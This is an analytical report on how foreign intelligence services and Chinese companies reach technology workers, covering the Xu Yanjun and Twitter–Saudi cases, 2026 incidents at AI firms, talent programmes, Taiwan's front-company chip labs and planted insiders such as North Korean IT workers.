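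In March 2017 David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, received a message on LinkedIn. The sender, Chen Feng, claimed to run the international exchange office at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and invited Zheng to speak there. Zheng specialised in fan blades made of composite materials, a technology that GE had spent heavily to develop. He was already planning to visit family in China and agreed to speak in May. He told Chen that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he copied five of the company's export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission.

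In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui". After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and presentation, and Zheng understood that the money really came from Xu. Everything Zheng had seen so far would have been normal on an academic visit. Xu then told him he was welcome to return and give another talk.

The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. On the FBI's instructions, he told Xu that he was interested in another exchange but that GE was sending him to Europe in the spring. Xu offered to meet him there, asked him to bring his work computer, and remarked that the earlier files contained "pretty good stuff". Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and several blank memory cards. Investigators also recovered photographs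 of Zheng and his family, and a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about the fan blades.

This is good evidence of what Xu wanted. It can't show whether Zheng would have handed over the computer, because by then he was working for the FBI.

Xu paid little for the chance of a large gain. The trial judge estimated that Xu intended to cause GE a loss of about $50 million, assuming a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's business for one year. That estimate is hypothetical, but it explains why an intelligence service would spend months on one engineer. Xu's targets generally had some connection with China, which explains why he chose them but doesn't indicate whether they would have helped him.

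A jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Court of Appeals affirms conviction, prison sentence for Chinese government intelligence officer*, calls him the first Chinese government intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. The Sixth Circuit rejected his appeal in July 2024. President Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, Fox News reported. Ji Chaoqun went home in the same exchange. China did not name the people it got back, but said at least three were citizens held for "political purposes", according to Fortune (2024).

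### The Twitter case

The approach to Twitter's staff began in June 2014, when Ahmad Abouammo, an American who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, showed a group of Saudi entrepreneurs around its San Francisco headquarters. One of the visitors was Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. These facts come from *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Abouammo's appeal, and from an earlier order by the trial judge.

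Binasaker's first requests were routine. He wanted Twitter to verify the prince's account, and his foundation later complained of an impostor, a kind of problem Abouammo's job was to handle. In November 2014 Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company, asked Abouammo for 15 minutes to discuss their "mutual interest". He described himself as an adviser to a very senior member of the royal family. Six days after they met, Abouammo wrote to Binasaker proposing a meeting in London. So Almutairi was a go-between for two men who already knew each other. Prosecutors charged him as part of the scheme, but he has not stood trial.

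In London that December, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo used an internal tool to open the account's records, where staff could see a user's email address, phone number and IP address. He did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. Meanwhile, Binasaker sent him a file on @mujtahidd and, in February 2015, wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. Two more transfers of $100,000 each followed after Abouammo left Twitter. When one of them arrived, he asked whether Binasaker needed anything from the company.

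By then Binasaker had another contact inside Twitter. Abouammo had introduced him to Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who could see more user data than Abouammo could and who wanted a job in Saudi Arabia. Alzabarah also sent his CV to Almutairi, and in May 2015 he flew to Washington to meet Binasaker. A week later, the day before Abouammo left Twitter, Alzabarah opened the @mujtahidd records himself. Whatever Abouammo intended, his introduction gave the Saudis a replacement for him.

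Twitter's logs had recorded the first of these look-ups in December 2014. The New York Times later reported that someone warned the company in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. Managers questioned him that December, and he said he had made the look-ups out of curiosity, according to the FBI's original complaint. He and his family left for Saudi Arabia the next day, and he went to work for the prince's foundation. Prosecutors have charged him too, but he has never stood trial, so the accusation remains unproven.

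FBI agents visited Abouammo at his home in Seattle in October 2018. He told them the watch was worth about $500 and that he had passed on no private data. When they asked for proof that Binasaker had paid him for consulting, he went upstairs and emailed them an invoice. The file's metadata showed he had created it while they waited downstairs.

Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, and the trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on what he saw. The prosecution relied on the sequence of requests, look-ups and payments. In 2022 the jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

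On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of the former Twitter employee's six convictions. It ruled that prosecutors should have tried the charge of falsifying the invoice in Washington state, where he made it. The ruling did not affect the other five convictions, according to *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, a Reuters story in the Star-Telegram. The Ninth Circuit had already set aside his sentence and ordered a new one, and he left prison in June 2025.

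The Twitter case is the closest proven parallel to an insider at an AI laboratory, because both men worked at a technology company whose systems let them see much more than their tasks required. It differs in that Twitter was not an AI company, and the Saudis wanted to identify critics rather than learn how its technology worked.

### The 2026 cases

The clearest account of an approach to an AI researcher comes from an engineer in Google's AI division, who spoke anonymously to the New York Times. According to IANS's summary of the article, a woman started talking to him at a gym in New York in 2026. She claimed to come from a small Californian town near where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and told Google's security team. He later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper.

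If she was a spy, she had already spotted him and was beginning to develop him, and the story about the town suggests she had read up on him first. But she hadn't asked for any information, and the published account doesn't identify her or a country. The people who judged her "most likely a spy" have not explained their reasons.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November to an affair with Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. According to press reports cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated. Three House committee chairmen have called her a "publicly reported"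 Chinese intelligence asset, but they were referring to the same press coverage, so their statement is not independent confirmation.

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information and had not believed she was a spy (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that the government had never warned him about her in a "defensive" briefing, the kind given to likely targets. If officials had been watching her, they may have kept quiet to protect the surveillance, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

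Some senators did not accept his account. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say". Jensen Huang conceded that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the board. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. We can't infer anything about Alice Huang from that, since a target can behave lawfully while someone collects information about him.

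Most of the hearing concerned whether intermediaries, possibly including Megaspeed, had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. A company could smuggle chips without a spy, so evidence about diversion can't settle the question about her. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, made a point more relevant to recruitment. He argued that spies also influence their targets, and that Jensen Huang was lobbying Congress while he was seeing her (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). An intelligence service might value an executive for his access to ministers and customers even if he never revealed a technical secret.

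Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in 2025, is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. It was plugged into a USB port on the back of a television and covered with toilet paper, according to The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026). According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. They allege that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

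Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting, says his lawyer wrote in a request for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. A judge approved his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. Prosecutors then asked the court to revoke it, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer.

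In the Twitter case, prosecutors had written evidence that a Saudi official was interested in a particular account, log entries showing that Abouammo opened it, and evidence of large payments from the same official. No comparable evidence about Alfozan is public. Even if he did hide the recorder, he could have done it for himself or for a private buyer, and knowing a member of a royal family does not show that he took instructions from one.

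### How talent programmes recruit

A talent programme can reach the same researchers openly, with the sponsor's name on the contract. These programmes still use intermediaries, because a ministry has few ways to find the right specialist in a foreign city. Alex Joske, in *Hunting the Phoenix* (2020), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counted 600 overseas "talent-recruitment stations" working for Chinese authorities. Professional associations, alumni groups and companies ran them, often alongside their ordinary activities. Some contracts paid a station up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000 at the time) for each recruit, plus a yearly sum for running costs.

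With a broker of this kind, unlike a cut-out, the recruit normally learns who the sponsor is. The broker's fee still affects the advice the recruit gets. A broker who earns $30,000 when the recruit signs has little reason to suggest that the recruit first show the contract to their employer's lawyer.

Researchers who don't want to move can often sign a part-time contract. Under China's best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, a part-time recruit could keep a job abroad and spend about two months a year in China. The advantage for the sponsor over hiring someone outright is that the recruit's knowledge stays current. But the two employers then have competing claims to the recruit's ideas. Some of the contracts that a US Senate subcommittee published in 2019 gave the Chinese institution rights to the recruit's work.

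Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted for concealing foreign work that he could lawfully have accepted had he declared it. Wuhan University of Technology offered him up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million to set up a laboratory. In December 2021 a jury found him guilty of lying to American funding agencies about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and of hiding the income and a Chinese bank account from the tax authorities. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets, and his sentence included no further prison time. In 2025 he openly took a post in Shenzhen.

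Hiding a foreign post is not always criminal. Prosecutors charged Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, over an undisclosed position at a Chinese university. A jury convicted him on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of the convictions, and an appeal court overturned the remaining one in 2024. It held that the government had not shown that his false statement to the university could have affected any federal funding decision.

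Staff at an AI company usually have no government research grant, so the rules used to prosecute Lieber may not apply to them. Their employment contracts probably forbid a second job without permission. Someone who takes one secretly risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but has not necessarily committed a crime. Handing over trade secrets or export-controlled technology is a crime, whether or not the second job is secret. Applicants to talent programmes can commit it before they are accepted, because they compete partly by describing what they would bring. Prosecutors used Linwei Ding's application against him.

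Abouammo's main conviction rests on another law, which makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years. Ordinary lawful business is exempt, so a declared teaching contract with a foreign university would not normally break this law. A researcher who keeps their job in California and secretly answers a foreign government's questions about it could be breaking it, even if the answers contain no trade secrets.

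## Front companies that hire whole research teams

An engineer who secretly answers a foreign government's questions has to deceive their employer. A front company avoids this by employing the engineers itself. It already owns whatever they design at work, so nobody has to smuggle out files.

The fullest public record of such companies comes from Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Under the Cross-Strait Act, which governs Taiwan's dealings with mainland China, a Chinese company needs official approval to do business or recruit there. Chip designers have almost no chance of getting it, because Taiwanese law prohibits Chinese investment in chip design (Lee, Reuters, March 2026). A Chinese chip designer that wants a team in Taiwan must therefore give up or hide who it is. Most of the companies described here wanted people who design or make chips, in two cases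 AI chips, so they offer a close parallel to AI laboratories but no direct evidence about them.

### A well-paid job with an American company

In the spring of 2020, a 32-year-old chip designer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he understood to be an American company with an ambitious plan for an AI chip. It paid him $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average in Taiwan and enough to send his two children to a private school. He later told his story to Rest of World, a non-profit news site, for *Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs*, an investigation by Kinling Lo published in September 2026. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) summarises the investigation in detail.

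After a while the designer noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague. Everyone in the weekly meetings where he handed over his code and chip designs was in Nanjing. For an American company, the lack of any American on the calls is harder to explain than the location or the pay. Many genuine American chip companies employ engineers in China, and a start-up may well pay double for a good designer.

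Taiwanese investigators raided the office in August 2021. They alleged that it was a front for a Nanjing company whose Chinese name differed from the office's by one character, and that it had no permission to operate in Taiwan. The office closed. The designer said he had stayed because he liked the work.

Nothing in the published account suggests that he brought secrets from a previous employer. But a weekly design meeting is a good setting for elicitation, whether or not anyone plans it. For example, a manager in Nanjing might ask why the memory on the new chip isn't closer to the processing cores, and the designer might reply that his last team tried that and the chip overheated. The manager has then learned about another company's failed experiment without the designer realising he disclosed it.

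Employees in his position can also end up in legal trouble. Vincent Huang, a Taipei lawyer, has represented more than a dozen people whom investigators called in for questioning. He told Rest of World that some struggled to prove they could not have found out who was funding their employer. The Blue Ocean designer has since turned down another small chip company because he could find little information about it. He now works for an American one, which he checked before joining.

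### Names on the company papers

Cheng Lun Huang, a senior prosecutor in Hsinchu, told Rest of World that a company can hide its Chinese origin by registering as a firm from another country or by putting a non-Chinese person's name on the filing.

Gongjin Electronics, a Chinese maker of networking equipment, first applied to register in Taiwan through the proper process, but the authorities refused because of its alleged ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors say it then set up in Taiwan through a foreign investment structure with a Japanese citizen as its representative, while the money to run the office still came from China. In May 2021, the Taiwanese company tied to Gongjin was the target of the first big raid in Hsinchu's Tai Yuen industrial park.

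Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau, roughly the equivalent of the FBI, said that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, set up a branch in Taiwan that posed as a Samoan company and tried to hire local engineers. SMIC did not respond to requests for comment, the Taipei Times reported in March 2025. A Samoan registration is poor evidence of a front company by itself, because many Taiwanese businesses lawfully hold investments through Samoa. This is presumably also why the branch attracted little attention.

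TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, reported that Yunhe Zhiwang, a Shanghai company that designs networking chips for data centres, hid its ownership behind a Singaporean firm and hired former Intel and Microsoft employees. A longtime engineer at an American company might not hesitate to accept a job with a Singaporean employer.

The nominee lends the company a name and takes on much of the legal risk, because the real owner is usually out of reach on the mainland. In November 2025 a court document revealed that Taiwan had issued an arrest warrant for Pete Lau, the founder of the Chinese phone maker OnePlus. Prosecutors say that OnePlus had run an unauthorised software research unit in Taiwan since 2014 and recruited more than 70 engineers for it. Lau did not respond to Rest of World's request for comment. Two Taiwanese citizens accused of running the unit for him are the ones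 facing trial in Taiwan.

Some companies deny hiring engineers at all. When investigators raided chip designer VeriSilicon's Taiwanese subsidiary in 2022, the company's chief executive, Wayne Dai, told Chinese media that the office only handled sales and had never employed engineers.

### Bitmain and the manager's old colleagues

A front company has no reputation, so it needs some other way to attract good engineers. Bitmain, a Beijing company best known for its cryptocurrency mining machines, allegedly relied on one man's contacts.

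In March 2021, prosecutors in New Taipei alleged that Bitmain, which wanted to develop AI chips, had created a new company in China with a Taiwanese engineer as chairman. According to prosecutors, he recruited colleagues from his former employer and formed a headhunting team, which set up a research centre in Taiwan. The team allegedly offered people double their salaries and advertised openly on Taiwanese job sites. The Taipei Times reported that investigators searched Bitmain's two Taiwanese units, WiseCore Technology and IC Link, and questioned 19 people. Investigators suspected Bitmain of illegally recruiting hundreds of engineers over three years. Bitmain did not respond to requests for comment.

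Local media reported that IC Link alone hired 200 engineers in 2018 from Taiwanese chip designers such as MediaTek, at annual salaries of $247,000 to $388,000. Lee Pei-ing, president of the memory-chip maker Nanya, said Chinese competitors typically lured away a manager, who then recruited former colleagues.

A former manager knows who on the old team solved the hard problems, which a CV may not show. Engineers who would ignore a message from an unknown company will listen to someone they used to work for, and may ask about the project rather than about who the shareholders are. A team that has already worked together also becomes productive sooner. Carol Lin, a law professor in Hsinchu, warned that if such engineers bring trade secrets with them, a Chinese rival can learn about a Taiwanese company's past failures as well as its successes.

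The company the researchers leave sees a series of resignations from one team, all to join the same little-known employer. Many honest start-ups begin the same way, so this pattern is only a reason to find out who the employer is.

High pay makes the manager's job easier, though accounts differ on how high it is. John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip designer MicroIP, told Rest of World that Chinese offers often reached five times a Taiwanese salary, and that he had heard of ten. Lee spoke of three to five times. The two cases with more detail, Blue Ocean and Bitmain, both involved doubled pay. The very large multiples may be real offers to a few senior people, or they may be exaggerated.

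Bitmain may have had another way of using Taiwanese expertise besides IC Link. SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion* reports that a mainland company called Beijing Jingshi worked with WiseCore to place orders with TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. If that is correct, WiseCore gave Bitmain both designers and access to a factory. SecDev says the two methods particularly helped Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate that makes AI chips. Reuters reported in 2024 that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo after one of its chips matched a component inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

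### Canaan's service fees

The clearest account of how salary money reaches staff in Taiwan concerns Canaan Creative, another Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining hardware, which has also sold AI chips. In January 2025, prosecutors in Hsinchu announced charges and deferred prosecutions (agreements to drop a case if the suspect meets certain conditions) in connection with Canaan and two other Chinese companies. The Taipei Times did not say who was charged and who received a deferred prosecution, and its report includes no reply from Canaan.

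According to prosecutors, a Taiwanese citizen surnamed Chen set up a company for Canaan in 2017 to avoid regulators' attention. From 2018 to 2024 he recruited a team of engineers, who uploaded their data to Canaan's servers in Beijing through virtual private networks, encrypted connections that most technology companies use. Canaan paid the company $15.42 million in "service fees", which covered salaries, research and other costs.

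If Canaan had bought shares in the Taiwanese company, it would have needed approval and been listed as an owner. A service fee makes it look like a customer instead. The Taiwanese company invoices a foreign client for engineering work, and its accounts resemble those of thousands of legitimate contractors. The difference is who carries the risk. A genuine contractor quotes a price, makes a profit or a loss, and usually wants other clients. If Canaan also paid the salaries and running costs, as prosecutors allege, it was in practice the employer.

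The sum suggests a fairly small team. $15.42 million over seven years is about $2.2 million a year, which is little for an established hardware company to spend on a research department. Even if all of it had gone on salaries, it would have paid for only about 18 engineers at the Blue Ocean rate, or about 37 at the Taiwanese average.

Prosecutors described a similar arrangement at Naura, a Beijing company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment. They said a citizen surnamed Wang had run a front company for Naura since 2019, and that 26 engineers from Naura's Taiwan office had moved to it by 2023. They said the money kept arriving, now labelled "agency fees". When the investigation became public, Naura told Bloomberg News that its office followed local law and that "there is no poaching". The third company, Blue X Micro, allegedly used the Taiwanese branch of an American company as a front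 for research on Bluetooth chips.

Staff seldom see the company's invoices, but they may see other records. ACTT, a Chengdu supplier of chip designs, was one of an earlier group of eight accused companies. Prosecutors alleged that it told its Taiwanese staff to register for health insurance through trade unions or district offices. The Taipei Times reported that this kept the company's name off the insurance records. Employees may not recognise the owner's name, but they can notice when a company avoids being recorded as their employer.

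The same eight companies included Emotibot, a Shanghai developer of conversational AI. Of all these cases, it is the closest to an AI laboratory. The report gives no details of whom Emotibot hired or how, beyond the general accusation that the companies concealed their backgrounds.

### What the totals count

According to previously unpublished figures that the Investigation Bureau gave Rest of World, the bureau had completed 166 investigations over six years into technology companies it suspected of hiding ties to China, and more were under way. It had also closed 67 investigations into suspected trade-secret theft linked to China.

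Rest of World then searched Taiwan's public court records and found judgments in 36 of the 166 cases. All 36 were convictions for running a technology business without approval, and 33 involved companies doing research and development or chip design.

Some news reports have given 36 as the number of convictions from the campaign. TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*, for example, says the 166 investigations resulted in 36 convictions. That figure is a minimum, because Taiwanese courts do not release a case's records until they have reached a judgment, so pending cases do not appear in a search of the database. The Hsinchu prosecutors' office alone has charged nearly 190 people in around 60 cases, although some of those may be for theft of secrets. Some of the other 130 cases may be awaiting trial, and in others prosecutors may have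 deferred the charges or found too little evidence to bring any. They should therefore not be counted as acquittals, and 36 out of 166 (about 22%) is not a conviction rate.

All 36 convictions were also for operating without the permit, which is far easier to prove than theft. They don't show that the companies took anyone's secrets.

The searches come in rounds, usually with a new list of company names. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* describes the latest round, in July and August 2026. After the previous year's round, an investigator told the Taipei Times (2025) that the bureau conducted around 25 to 30 such investigations a year. The four most recent rounds fit that estimate.

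| Round | Companies | Sites searched | People questioned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 | Taipei Times |
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 | Taipei Times |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 | Lee |
| July–August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 | The Next Web |

The companies in the August 2026 announcement include the chip designer Goke Microelectronics, the display-chip designer Shenzhen Torey, the battery maker CosMX and Aosheng, which makes carbon-fibre composites. The economics ministry has revoked CosMX's permission for a representative office in Taiwan. Rest of World counted 18 technology companies in the announcement rather than 17. According to the bureau, some suspects posed as Taiwanese or foreign businesses and others recruited through staffing agencies, so the company that signs an employee's contract may be only an intermediary. The Next Web noted that none of the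 17 had been convicted.

These rounds reflect how active investigators are, not how much covert hiring is going on. The campaign began in 2020, when the bureau assigned all 2,000 of its investigators to it, and seems to have peaked the following year with raids on 100 companies. The smaller numbers since then could mean fewer offenders or fewer raids. Counts of companies and cases are also not interchangeable, since one case may cover several companies. The raids come years after the hiring. Canaan's alleged front opened in 2017 and the OnePlus unit in 2014.

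Hui He, who leads research on the Chinese semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, thinks poaching has slowed over the past three to five years. She attributes this to tighter rules in Taiwan and the United States and a better supply of chip engineers in China.

The penalties may have deterred some companies, but the fines are small compared with the sums involved. TechRadar reports fines of about $3,800 to $800,000 and prison sentences of up to three years. The largest fine is about 5% of what Canaan allegedly spent on its Taiwanese team. An editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that such penalties had not stopped "desperate" Chinese companies and called for stricter ones. Three years in prison is, however, a more serious penalty for a nominee who lives in Taiwan than a fine is for a company in Beijing.

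### Do these companies only follow the market?

Hui He also objects to the way Taiwan describes these companies. She told Rest of World that Chinese firms had expanded into Taiwan, as they had into South Korea and the United States, to obtain products and reach customers, and had hired local staff in the process. She said they followed "market principles", and pointed out that Western and Taiwanese chip companies also hire staff in China. In 2022 Ma Xiaoguang, then a spokesman for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office, went further, saying that the raids had a political purpose and that Taiwan's governing party was "smearing and intimidating" mainland companies.

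On this view, the concealment results from Taiwanese law. Gongjin's history supports that, since according to prosecutors it asked for permission first and hid only after the authorities refused. A company that designs chips would be refused permission. Engineers with Taiwanese training also reach Chinese companies openly, through TSMC's plants in Shanghai and Nanjing. *Star Hostage* (2025), a study of TSMC's position between China and Taiwan, reports considerable movement of engineers between those plants and Chinese-owned ones. It adds that some of the Chinese-owned plants supply organisations under sanctions, but that such movement between technology companies is not unusual.

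In at least one case, prosecutors described a purely commercial aim. They accused Luxshare, a Chinese supplier to Apple, of poaching staff from its Taiwanese competitor Catcher to win Apple's orders. BTW Media reported that Taiwan later accused eight mainland companies, including Luxshare, of poaching.

This hiring is often attributed to state strategy rather than ordinary commercial competition. *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply* (Simov and Swanström, 2025) treats poaching, shell companies and joint ventures as parts of Beijing's strategy for acquiring technology. Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, also reported in April 2026 that China was using indirect channels to recruit talent and get round international restrictions, according to The Decoder's *China actively targeting Taiwan's chip talent and technology, security report says*. State strategy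 and commercial motives can both be at work, because a company can seek profits in an industry that its government wants to build up.

State money appears in some of the cases. Prosecutors said that the chip company Hestia Power brought capital into Taiwan through shell companies in third countries, and that part of it came from China's national chip investment fund. Tongfang, whose alleged front recruited a research team of nearly 100 people, belongs to a state-owned nuclear corporation. Goke is on an American trade blacklist of military end users, according to 大纪元's *台湾调查17家中企非法挖角高科技人才* (2026). 大纪元 is the Chinese edition of the Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. Heise's *China is said to have illegally poached chip engineers for many years* reports an allegation that the companies raided in March 2025 had state support.

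A subsidy is weak evidence of espionage, because the United States, Japan and South Korea also pay companies to make chips. None of the published accounts of these cases identifies an intelligence officer who chose the targets, wrote the questions or paid the staff, as Xu Yanjun did with the aviation experts he invited to China. Most of the named principals are companies that wanted a phone chip, an AI chip or a better mining machine. Chinese law does oblige organisations to help the intelligence services when asked, so a service could later obtain a front company's designs, but it is not known whether this has happened in these cases.

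The market objection is weakest on the treatment of the engineers. Taiwan's ban explains why a company would hide from the authorities, and that may well require hiding from its staff too. But the staff still lose a choice that mattered to some of them. The Blue Ocean designer told Rest of World that he had decided not to join companies "that risk falling into a gray area involving Chinese investments". He could not apply that decision to an employer that called itself American.

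Some recruits know who they are working for. Prosecutors alleged that in 2019 a co-founder of Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, directed two former Xiaomi executives to set up a separate chip operation in Taiwan, and that Xiaomi's Beijing subsidiary paid for it. A court convicted both executives in 2024 of operating a business illegally. Xiaomi has not publicly responded. The executives plainly knew whom they had worked for, but it is less clear how many of the two dozen or more engineers on their team did. An engineer who guessed and avoided asking would be neither fully deceived nor fully informed.

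### Outside Taiwan

Nicholas Eftimiades, who used to track Chinese economic espionage for the US Defense Department, told Rest of World that this way of hiring seems "more specific to Taiwan", at least in the chip industry. But parts of it clearly exist elsewhere.

The closest comparison is a case in South Korea. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people, including former Samsung executives and engineers, over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of production steps by hand, and that recruits had joined through a shell company. According to prosecutors, the recruits knew they were going to work for a Chinese chipmaker. If so, the shell company hid their recruitment from Samsung and the Korean authorities, whereas Blue Ocean allegedly also hid its owner from the people it recruited.

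Another Korean case also involved a trusted manager, but his company was not disguised. Choi Jin-seog, a former senior executive at both Samsung and its rival SK Hynix, ran a chip company in the Chinese city of Chengdu with investment from the city government, and hired Korean engineers for it. Korean police accused him of using stolen Samsung technology there. He had denied earlier charges of stealing plans for a Samsung factory.

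South Korea restricts the export of certain technologies but allows Chinese companies to open chip-design offices, so those companies have less reason to hide who they are. The same has largely been true of the United States, where Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley under its own name in 2014. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study of Chinese economic espionage for a Washington think tank, calls insiders the most damaging route by which American technology leaks. In a prominent European insider case, a Rotterdam court sentenced a former employee of the Dutch chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison in July 2025 for passing technical information to Russia.

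Eftimiades is probably right that Taiwan has more of these companies, because its law gives them a strong reason to hide. But Taiwan also has a task force that has spent six years looking for them. In a country that allows Chinese investment, a hidden owner might break no law by hiring a team, which would leave prosecutors with no reason to investigate. Eftimiades suggested that the United States had its "hands full" with theft inside its own borders.

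This method would be easier to use for AI software than for chips. A chip designer eventually needs a factory, and its orders can be traced, as Sophgo's were. A team that develops training methods needs little more than laptops and rented computing power, and it can work wherever its engineers live. If more governments bar Chinese companies from owning AI businesses, more of those companies will have the same reason to hide their ownership that Chinese chip designers already have in Taiwan.

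## Placing an agent or an impostor on the payroll

A planted insider takes a job at the target, whereas a front company draws engineers away from the companies that trained them. Some planted insiders apply under their own names, with real degrees and work histories, and hide only their loyalty. Others are impostors who use an invented or stolen identity.

Employers need different checks for impostors and for agents who use their real identities. To catch an impostor, they can look for evidence of a false identity, such as a forged passport or a laptop operated from another continent. An agent using a real identity will pass every identity check. To catch them, the employer would have to discover an undeclared payment, a second job or contact with a foreign service, and these may have left no record that a private company can lawfully see.

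### A true name and a hidden loyalty

Ji Chaoqun, the engineering student in Chicago who sent Chinese intelligence details of possible recruits, also tried to become an insider. In 2016 he enlisted in the US Army Reserve through a programme that offered a quick route to citizenship for foreigners with skills the military needed. On his application, he denied having had any contact with foreign governments in the previous seven years, and he didn't mention his handler to the Army officer who later interviewed him.

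In 2018 Ji told an undercover American agent, whom he took for a Chinese intelligence officer, that once he had citizenship and a security clearance he would look for a job at the CIA, the FBI or NASA. He wanted to work in cybersecurity there because that would give him access to the agency's databases. The jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent and of lying to the Army, but acquitted him of wire fraud. In January 2023 a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

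The Army's question didn't stop Ji, because an agent can lie, but it made his lie a crime that prosecutors could prove. A company gets a weaker form of this benefit if it asks applicants to declare outside employers and funding, because it can then dismiss someone who lied without having to prove espionage.

Ji never joined any of the agencies he named, so his case is evidence only of the plan. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, $70,000 and encouraged him to seek US government work. He failed the State Department's entrance exam twice, then applied unsuccessfully to the CIA. He pleaded guilty in 2010 and was sentenced to four years in prison. Ana Montes, by contrast, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there as an analyst for 16 years before the FBI arrested her.

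As far as public records show, no court has convicted anyone of joining an AI laboratory in order to spy on it. There may be few such people. A laboratory rejects most applicants, and those it hires may be placed on a team that knows nothing the intelligence service wants, whereas an employee recruited after hiring already has access. But real cases may also stay hidden. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years without being caught at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which vets its staff far more closely than a company can. Anthropic, by comparison, has existed only since 2021. A company that suspects an employee may prefer a quiet dismissal to a public trial. Prosecutors also need evidence of foreign direction, which may exist only in intercepts that the government doesn't want to reveal.

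The absence of public cases should only slightly change anyone's opinion about whether foreign services have placed people in AI laboratories. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they have placed five people, each with a 10% chance of becoming a public case within a few years. The chance that none of the five has surfaced by then is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If there were no planted insiders, the chance of seeing no cases would be 100%, which is less than twice as high.

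### How a North Korean programmer gets an American job

Impostors are much better documented than agents, mainly because North Korea has trained thousands of programmers to take remote jobs under other people's names. They work from North Korea, China, Russia and other countries. UN resolutions require member states to send home almost all North Koreans who earn money on their territory, so few employers could lawfully hire these programmers under their own names. The main purpose is to earn money for the state. It takes an estimated 85–90% of what the workers bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

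North Korea rejects such accusations. RTHK (2026) reported that after eleven governments issued a joint alert in July 2026, a North Korean spokesperson called it "illogical" for the United States to complain of cyber threats from others when it has an enormous cyber force of its own.

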